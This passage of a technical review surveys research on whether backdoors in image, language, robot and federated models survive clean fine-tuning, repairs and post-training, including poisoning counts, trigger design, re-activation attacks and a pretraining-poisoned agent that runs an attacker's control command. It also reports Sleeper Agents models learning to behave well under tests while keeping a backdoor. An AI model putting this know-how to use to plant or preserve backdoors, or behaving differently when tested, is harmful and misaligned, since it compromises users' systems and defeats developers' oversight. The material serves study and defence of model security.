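Adding poison was less reliable, because as the poisoned share rose, survivability first increased and then fell to zero for every attack on both datasets. This contradicts the formula but fits the pattern Wu and colleagues found for fine-tuning in BackdoorBench. Poisoning two or five updates instead of one generally made the backdoor last longer after the attacker stopped, although the effect varied by attack and dataset.

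### A learning rate that shortens a backdoor's life

The theory also suggests that larger steps remove backdoors faster. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, survivability fell to zero, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 92% to 60% over 15 updates.

Raising the learning rate to 0.5 and then lowering it back to zero within each update avoided most of this damage. In most cases the attack success rate fell below 50% after a single update, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 91% after 15 updates. Survivability was zero even when attackers had poisoned five updates in a row. Training for four times as long at the ordinary rate had much less effect and used far more computing.

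Further training takes very little extra work for an owner who was going to update the model anyway. However, the evidence for this defence is limited because the attackers in these tests controlled only some of the data and used attacks that were not designed to survive it.

Clean updates can also hide a backdoor from detectors before they remove it. The detector Neural Cleanse flags any model that scores above 2. Models with a simple patch backdoor scored 3.13 on average before their first clean update and 1.00 after it. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch weaker backdoors made the results unstable and, at one setting, caused false alarms on clean models. An owner who plans to scan a downloaded model should therefore do so before fine-tuning it.

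### Preparing a backdoor for fine-tuning

The attacker in Cui and colleagues' study trains a language model, plants a backdoor and publishes the model for others to download. After that, the attacker has no access to it and doesn't know what users will train it to do.

The P-Trojan attack searches for a trigger that makes the backdoor's training examples push the model in a similar direction (called the gradient) to examples of the ordinary task. A user who later trains the model on the ordinary task then partly reinforces the backdoor.

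Cui and colleagues planted backdoors that made models refuse to answer sentiment questions, which ask whether a text is positive or negative. To try to remove the backdoors, they fine-tuned the models on clean sentiment data. They then fine-tuned them on mathematics and programming with some sentiment data mixed in. The table shows the ASR at each stage for two of the three models.

| Model | Attack | At release | After clean-up | After new tasks |
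|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fixed trigger of rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trigger optimised only for success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct editing of weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fixed trigger of rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Trigger optimised only for success at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
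| Llama-3.2-1B | Direct editing of weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the attacks had a perfect ASR at release but only one lasted, so testing at release is almost useless for judging durability.

Cui and colleagues give a mathematical reason why similar gradients help. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance Δ, the loss on the backdoor task rises by at most

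(β/2)Δ² − cΔs

where s is the similarity of the two gradients, from −1 to 1, and β and c are constants. The loss can't rise at all while Δ is below 2cs/β, so tripling s triples the amount of fine-tuning that is guaranteed not to weaken the backdoor. In the smallest model, the fixed trigger had a similarity of 0.20 and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% in the clean-up. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. For longer fine-tuning, the Δ² term dominates and the guarantee disappears, so the evidence for durability over several tasks comes from the experiments.

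Those experiments mixed in sentiment data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an old skill, and this helped the attacker. With the sentiment data, P-Trojan's ASR on the Qwen model was 100% and accuracy on sentiment was 88%. Without it, they fell to 67% and 81%. Users who protect an old skill may therefore also protect a backdoor attached to it, while those who don't need the skill can weaken the backdoor without losing anything they need.

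P-Trojan may also lower the model's accuracy enough for a careful user to notice. After both rounds of fine-tuning, the Qwen model with this backdoor solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model and about 54% for models with the other backdoors. When Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds, the P-Trojan model solved about 58%, so the attack may not always cause this loss.

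### Catching a backdoor that survives training

P-Trojan is much weaker against a detector than against fine-tuning. BadActs, which checks a model's internal activity for each input, caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. Cui and colleagues think these false alarms may limit the detector's practical use.

Suppose ten in 10,000 requests contain the trigger. The detector would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 requests without it, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Refusing every flagged request would ruin a public chatbot. But the owner could send them to a different model, which would take about 10% more computing and reduce the ASR to about 1%. An attacker who had already made the backdoor durable would still need to do more work to evade detection.

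### Sleeper agents and safety training

The best-known study of backdoors that survive further training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its main experiment. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with exploitable flaws when it stated the next. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. With the trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as without it.

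Adversarial training provokes bad behaviour and trains the model not to repeat it. In some cases this made the backdoor harder to find. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor. Developers who didn't know the trigger could easily have believed the training had worked.

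Not every backdoor in a language model survives fine-tuning. The fixed-trigger backdoors in Cui and colleagues' study almost disappeared from the two larger models after one round of clean-up. This may be because the clean-up used the same task as the backdoor, while safety training mostly teaches general good behaviour. The models and triggers also differed, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered most.

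A more recent paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), records a backdoored model's ASR as a developer turns it into an agent, first after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. Measuring after each stage makes it possible to tell which one weakened the backdoor. The researchers also look for properties of the released model that are associated with longer survival, and use them to refine the backdoor before release. As with P-Trojan, the attacker does all the work before the developer starts training.

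### Backdoors in robots

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further training breaks a backdoor in a robot's control model. One might expect it to do so easily, because the backdoor has to steer a long series of movements. The model in the test turns camera images and written instructions into movements. When a particular object was in view, the backdoored model completed a pick-and-place task chosen by the attacker instead of the one in its instructions.

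The attacker poisoned 1% of the demonstrations but also controlled the training. On a simulated set of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered attempts. Two earlier attacks with the same poisoning rate reached 7.6% and 14.8%. The low poisoning rate is therefore possible only because the attacker has access to the training process and uses a more elaborate training method.

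Huang and colleagues then trained the finished model on clean demonstrations, or altered the camera images while it was running.

| Defence | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 clean training steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 clean training steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| Image compression | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Blurring | 91.0% | 72.6% |

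Most of the effect of clean training came in the first 1,000 steps. The further drop of four points could be due to chance, given 500 attempts per test. Part of the total drop came from the robot getting worse at its tasks in general. If success on the attacker's task had fallen in the same proportion as success on ordinary tasks, it would have dropped to about 82%. Blurring the images lowered the attack's success rate as much as 5,000 steps of clean training did.

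Defences that target unusual activity inside the model may do better. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) stored a robot backdoor in neurons that ordinary tasks rarely use. Removing neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.5% to 73.4%, while Circuit Breakers, which interrupts suspicious internal activity, cut it to 45.2%. Even that lower rate could be enough for an attacker if one wrong movement can injure somebody.

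### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

A repaired model can have a very low ASR and still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired models a little further with a few poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10, they planted each backdoor by poisoning 5% of the data (2,500 images), then repaired the model. They then retrained it for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger, depending on the attack. The table gives average ASRs for four attacks on ResNet-18.

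| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired by pruning neurons | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired by feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with a reconstructed trigger | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Repaired by path-aware minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Feature shift tuning, the earlier repair by Min and colleagues, at first left one of the lowest attack success rates, but then lost almost all its effect. On two datasets with more classes, Min and colleagues used 10 to 35 poisoned images, and the existing repairs failed again.

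The attacker needs ten or fewer images here instead of 2,500, but planting a new backdoor can also take very few. Min and colleagues chose such small numbers because ten images with a simple patch, instead of the five they used, would have noticeably raised the ASR of a model that had never had a backdoor. An attacker who can add images to the fine-tuning data may therefore save only a handful by restoring the old backdoor instead of planting a new one. The experiment is better evidence that the repairs leave something behind than that restoring a backdoor takes far fewer images than planting one.

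The backdoor can be removed more thoroughly if the defender repairs the model using the real trigger. The defender adds the trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger.

Min and colleagues compared this repair with ordinary ones by mixing the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions. With ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% before the backdoored model's share of the mixture got much beyond half. After repair with the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs had left the model too close to the backdoored one, so a little retraining could restore the backdoor.

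Path-aware minimization, the remedy they propose, pushes the repaired model further away. At each step, the defender moves a copy of the current weights W a distance ρ towards the backdoored weights W₀:

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

The defender calculates a correction to the model at that point, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to W. The training images include reconstructed triggers with correct labels.

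On CIFAR-10, the remedy lowered clean accuracy by about two points, which is roughly the limit Lukas and Kerschbaum set. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, and the ASR after retraining was still 7.5%. The remedy also needs a usable reconstruction of the trigger. GRASP makes triggers hard to reconstruct, so it might defeat the remedy, but Min and colleagues didn't test the two together.

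Some repairs also remove backdoors from larger models more thoroughly than others. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the models answer questions about pictures. After each of two pruning repairs, retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. After the paper's own repair, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, the ASR rose much more slowly as the researchers added poisoned examples.

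### Changing the trigger after a repair

An attacker who can't retrain a repaired model may be able to adjust the trigger instead. Min and colleagues trained a small network to make faint changes to triggered images, so that the repaired model classifies them as if someone had retrained it. This raised the ASR by an average of 66 points on CIFAR-10.

The paper describes the attack as needing only queries to the repaired model. But the attacker also needs a retrained copy of that model to imitate when building the attack, which is a lot of access. Training the network took 50 passes over 1,000 images, or about 50,000 evaluations of the repaired model. The same changes had an average ASR of only 32% on models repaired by other methods.

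Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for one small change to the trigger that works on every image. An attacker with access to the repaired model's weights raised the ASR by 77 points on average, while one who could only send inputs and read the model's scores raised it by 43.

The second attacker's main burden is the number of queries. Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed up to 10,000 for each of 1,000 poisoned images, or up to 10 million in total. Using fewer images made little difference to the result, so an attacker could use fewer and need far fewer queries. Still, a service that limits or monitors queries would make this attack harder.

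Small, carefully chosen changes can also fool networks that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the query attack reached an average ASR of 60% on repaired models and 57% on clean ones, so the old backdoor added little. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 41% and 14%, so the remains of the backdoor did help.

An attacker can avoid queries by repairing backdoored models themselves and finding a change that works on those. When Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this, the average ASR on models repaired by other methods was between 70% and almost 100%. The attacker has to do extra training and guess roughly how the owner repairs models, but sends no suspicious queries that the owner could notice.

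### Federated learning and attackers who have to return

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train one shared model. In each round, a server sends the model to some of them, each trains it on its own data, and the server averages the resulting updates. A malicious client can send an update that contains a backdoor, but it can't control what the others send in later rounds.

Earlier federated backdoors often faded once the attacker stopped taking part. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, made them last longer by putting the backdoor in weights that training changes relatively little, so honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. Across ten language and vision tasks, they found this could double the durability of the best existing backdoors.

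The value of that depends on how many clients the attacker controls. Suppose that the server picks s clients at random in each round and that the attacker controls a fraction f of them. A malicious client then takes part about once every 1/(fs) rounds. If a backdoor lasts L rounds after each malicious update, the attacker can keep it going when f is at least about

1 / (sL)

In an invented example, a server picks 100 of 10 million phones per round. If a backdoor lasts 50 rounds, the attacker needs to control 2,000 phones (0.02%) to have one picked every 50 rounds on average. Doubling the durability halves this to 1,000. The real number would probably be higher, since one malicious update among 100 may not be enough to plant a backdoor, and random selection sometimes leaves long gaps between the attacker's turns.

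Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), object that research on federated attacks assumes far too many compromised clients. In the invented example, compromising even 1% of clients means taking over 100,000 phones. They argue that most attacks do little damage when the share of compromised clients is realistic. The paper concentrates on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, so the objection doesn't fully apply to backdoors, which have to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. It is still a good reason to doubt any result that gives the number of malicious clients without the total.

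More durable attacks partly answer this objection, because they need fewer malicious updates. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked during a window of 100 rounds, and the ASR then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. The experiment ended at about that point, so the backdoor may have lasted much longer. The attack makes the model's internal representations of triggered images resemble those of the target class, so honest updates conflict less with the backdoor. If a backdoor in the invented example lasted 900 rounds after each malicious update, about 110 phones would be enough.

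*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested how long backdoors last with a defence running. The attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. The success rate of the paper's new attack remained high, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. So Neurotoxin's durability depends on the setting, and newer attacks have outlasted it.

In *DOPA* (2025), a single malicious client kept the ASR close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under several defences. Under a stronger defence, which discards extreme values before averaging, the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds. Both figures count training rounds and may include rounds when the attacker was still taking part, so they can't be used as L in the formula.

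Attacking more often doesn't always make a backdoor last longer. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), attackers who poisoned the model continuously reached an average peak success rate of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for those who poisoned it occasionally. In one setting, after the attackers stopped, the continuous attack's success rate took 53 rounds to settle below 25%, while the occasional attack's took 250. But an attacker who needs a 90% success rate would get little from either attack, and using a threshold as low as 25% favours backdoors that are weak but slow to fade.

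### Paying once, returning or re-entering

An attacker who plants a durable backdoor in one attempt usually needs control of the original training. Cui and colleagues' attacker chooses the trigger and trains the model, and Huang and colleagues' attacker controls how the robot model learns from its demonstrations. Neither has to return, but neither can correct the backdoor if it fails. Attackers in federated learning need less control at any one time, and they can adapt if their first attempt fails.

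Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a durable attack costs $1,000, while an ordinary one costs $50 and lasts ten updates. If the owner updates the model 100 times, repeating the ordinary attack costs $500 and is the better choice. Beyond 200 updates, the durable attack is cheaper.

The risk of getting caught can reverse this. If each return carries a 5% chance of discovery, an attacker has about a 40% chance of being discovered within ten returns and about a 64% chance within 20. A good detector on the training data may therefore deter this attacker more than a repair that forces a few extra returns.

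An attacker has to get back in only if the owner repairs the model. Doing so requires a way into later training data, a copy of the model to study or a large number of queries. An attacker who can get into the training data may need only a few more images to plant a new backdoor, and knowing the old trigger would not help the owner find the new one.

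## Experiments that follow poison through language model training

Developers pretrain a language model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then post-train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. An attacker who puts poisoned documents on the web can't control the post-training. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor in the pretrained model may therefore differ from the number needed to leave a working backdoor in the finished one. In the survival-cost notation, the first number is m_0(a), and post-training is treated as the defence D, even though developers don't do it to remove backdoors.

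Researchers know much more about planting backdoors in language models than about whether those backdoors survive later training. To test survival, they have to continue past the end of pretraining, where a planting experiment can stop, and run every later training stage.

### Early evidence for a fixed count

The idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share predates today's chatbots. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied models like CLIP, which learn from unchecked web data. Poisoning 300 of 3 million images gave an attack success rate of about 50%. Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed about 1% of the training data, which would be 30,000 images here.

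They then shrank the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned images the same. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about as strong in a set of 3 million examples as in one of 50,000. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million examples but weaker at two and three million. A fixed count therefore worked at every size only when it was well above the minimum.

For these comparisons, Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the model's embeddings of two unrelated pictures are when both carry the trigger. They didn't use attack success rate because it varies so much between runs that measuring it at three poisoning rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

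They also found an early sign that a planted backdoor may not survive when developers build on the model. Developers often train a small classifier on top of it, and sometimes the backdoor worked in the original model but not in the classifier.

### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents plant a gibberish backdoor in a language model, while 100 don't, by pretraining 72 models. They trained models of four sizes on the standard amount of text for each size, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time.

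The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

They didn't test any count between 100 and 250, so the true minimum could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5. That is still far less than the 43-fold growth in clean text, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion.

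Souly and colleagues ran a cheaper set of experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and public training snapshots. They resumed training from a snapshot and planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting a quarter, half or almost all of the way through the model's original training made no clear difference.

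Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. When poisoned documents are scattered at random through a huge dataset, they are spread across batches without any effort by the attacker.

### When the count decides and when the share does

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. There, the language-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass an attack success rate of 80% at all three dataset sizes.

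*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples contained no harmful answers, so a filter that looks for harmful text in answers would have missed them.

The developer's training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate of 80% rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate therefore has to supply enough poisoned examples for the worst case.

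They also searched for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5-turbo results and found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m is the poison count. According to this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the count needed for any given ASR by only about five. The formula is a rough guide at best. It gives a count of 32 for an ASR of 80% with 1,000 examples, well below the measured 50 to 90, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

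The share of poisoned examples matters more for a different kind of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies poison that makes a model's answers favour a particular politician, country or religion without a trigger. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each.

A reader's comment on the post by Draganov and colleagues offers a plausible explanation. Clean examples show the model behaving normally, so they counteract a change meant to affect all its behaviour, but not a backdoor whose rare trigger never appears in them. If that is right, the fixed count depends on the trigger being rare, and a trigger common in ordinary text would need more poison.

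### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with one particular name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from a copy of itself through text unrelated to those traits, so the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists.

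After training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the copy never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones raised the rate to at most 4%. The attacker therefore gained much more from the clean data, which a developer would normally supply, than from adding poison.

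In a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when a moderate share of the data was poisoned. With 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

The effect also appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". On new images of those digits, the patch worked almost every time, with or without extra clean data. Without the extra data, it worked only 9.8% of the time on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they never poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

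Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The task is the more prominent feature, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and training favours small changes. But ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the student shows no German there. Clean examples contain the task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

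L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(k + qn))

Here m is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants c and k set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the trigger and to the task, respectively, and c is much larger than k.

With the paper's illustrative values of 1,500 for c and 50 for k, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 500 poisoned examples, the strength cannot exceed 25%, however much clean data the developer adds. This fits the finding that one model needed at least about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

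The formula's match with the measured 0% and 72% is weak evidence, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration. The formula also implies that poison alone can never work, but 50,000 poisoned lists alone gave another model the trait. It leaves out the training algorithm, even though the German backdoor never appeared when the researchers switched to a simpler algorithm. It also doesn't predict that adding clean data would weaken the backdoor again at very low poisoning rates, as it did.

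All the language-model experiments fine-tuned two fairly small models, so they don't show whether the effect occurs in pretraining. For fine-tuning, they are a good reason not to judge a suspicious dataset by training a model only on that dataset. A developer could find nothing wrong with the 5,000 lists, mix them with similar clean data and end up with a working backdoor. Unrelated clean data didn't have this effect in the German experiment, where the rate of German answers fell to zero when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

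### What clean post-training removes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to pretrain language models on poisoned text and then check what effects of the poison remained after post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

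Three of the four attacks survived. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and it still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made the model repeat private text from its prompt. The third made it state false claims or favour certain products without any trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not survive.

The gibberish attack still had an effect when only 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens, was poisoned. But Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a much weaker standard than an attack success rate of 90%. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't separate the effect of the amount of poisoned text from the effect of its share of the training data.

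Souly and colleagues separated the two for planting backdoors, but they state that they didn't assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. They continued training some of the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Three backdoors that started with an attack success rate of nearly 100% faded slowly and unevenly. One of them weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two.

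Their appendices report much faster losses from clean fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples there had been. In another test, they took models with the language-switching backdoor and imitated safety training by training them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's ASR to below 30%, and 2,000 cut Pythia's to almost zero. They didn't run either test on the 72 models with the gibberish backdoor, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would have been enough for that backdoor to survive.

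Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar loss for a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave an attack success rate (ASR) of over 90%. After clean DPO or clean reinforcement learning from human preferences, the ASR was close to zero.

An attacker who can also poison the preference data can keep the backdoor working. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of nearly 100%. Poisoning only the preference pairs required 2% of them to reach 100%. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it restored a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data.

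Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget between the two stages works better than using it all in one. But they calculate the budget by adding percentages of two different datasets, so the attacks they compare don't use the same number of poisoned examples. The attacker also needs access to both datasets, and they don't quantify how hard that access is to get.

Post-training seems to remove backdoors best when it teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour. Safety training shows the model many harmful requests followed by refusals, which opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with such requests. But safety training includes no examples that oppose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a rare trigger. This doesn't explain every case. Developers also train models to write good code, yet the code-writing backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived,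 although the researchers planted those by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

### An agent that keeps its backdoor

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a more dangerous behaviour from pretraining to a finished agent. The agent carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run, and the backdoor makes it run a command that gives the attacker control of the machine.

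The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Post-training was clean and had three stages: fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker can only add documents to the web text and doesn't know how the developer will train the model.

The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger is a string that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to get it into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger is a feature of file names that occurs naturally on the target's computers, so the victim's own request can set off the backdoor.

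In their main results, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. They argue that this is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The usual ASR, which counts single attempts, is much lower. The table gives both measures after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

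| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts. An attacker who repeats the same prompt will often fail, and trying different prompts should work better.

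Clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor with the ordinary trigger. In the largest model, the 32-attempt success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The backdoor with the ordinary trigger survived even though half of the main fine-tuning data trained the model to write commands or code, so training on a closely related task doesn't always remove a backdoor.

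The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After post-training, they produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

The attack's success depended heavily on the design of the poisoned documents. The table gives results for documents that describe the behaviour in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitate conversations with an agent, at the same poisoning rate of 0.1%. In the largest model, these gave 32-attempt success rates of 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. An attacker who tried only this design might wrongly conclude that a 0.1% poisoning rate is far too low.

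### Less poison, and a lot of noise

Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model with the rare trigger, using a single run at each level.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

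Cutting the amount of poison 200-fold reduced the 32-attempt success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. The 20.0% figure overstates the attack's success at the higher poison level, because it comes from the best of three runs. The worst run reached 3.8%.

The backdoor technically survived with 2,500 documents, because the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But its single-attempt success rate was only 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The model with 50,000 documents did slightly worse than the one with 2,500, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

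Other runs show how large the noise can be. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, including 50,000 poisoned documents, had a 32-attempt success rate of 20.8% with the rare trigger. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0%. More poison surely doesn't weaken the attack that much, so a single run at each level can't show how success changes with the number of poisoned documents.

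With 250 documents, the success rate after post-training was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both triggers. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since pretraining one of the largest models took 16 GPUs four and a half days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours.

### Comparing planting with survival

Document counts overstate how much more poison a backdoor needs to survive than to be planted, because the documents differed in length. The agent experiment used 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor. But poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens in the agent experiments and 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so the agent experiment used only about 240 times as many poisoned tokens.

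| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | Works at the end of pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Not stated | 1 million | Measurable effect after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.07% success per attempt after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 1.8% success per attempt after post-training |
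| Hu and colleagues, ordinary trigger | About 500,000 | 100 million | 50.9% success per attempt after post-training |

Measured in tokens, the ratio falls from 2,000 to about 240. The better unit depends on the attacker. The number of documents matters to someone who has to get each page past a website's moderators, while someone who owns a website can make the pages as long as they like.

Neither ratio measures how much extra poison a backdoor needs to survive post-training. Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing a particular working command in response to varied requests, so the command backdoor might need more than 250 documents even without post-training. Hu and colleagues couldn't measure that directly, because a model that has only been pretrained can't yet act as an agent. After pretraining alone, the largest model's 32-attempt success rate with the ordinary trigger was 30.2%,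 and it rose to 92.0% once the model had learned the right format through fine-tuning.

The agent experiment also doesn't establish the minimum amount of poison an attacker needs. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues tested only 250 documents, which failed, and about 500,000, which worked. The number needed for the backdoor to survive could be anywhere in between. With the rare trigger, the single-attempt success rate never came close to 90%, so the experiments show only that 500,000 documents of this design are too few for an attacker who needs that rate.

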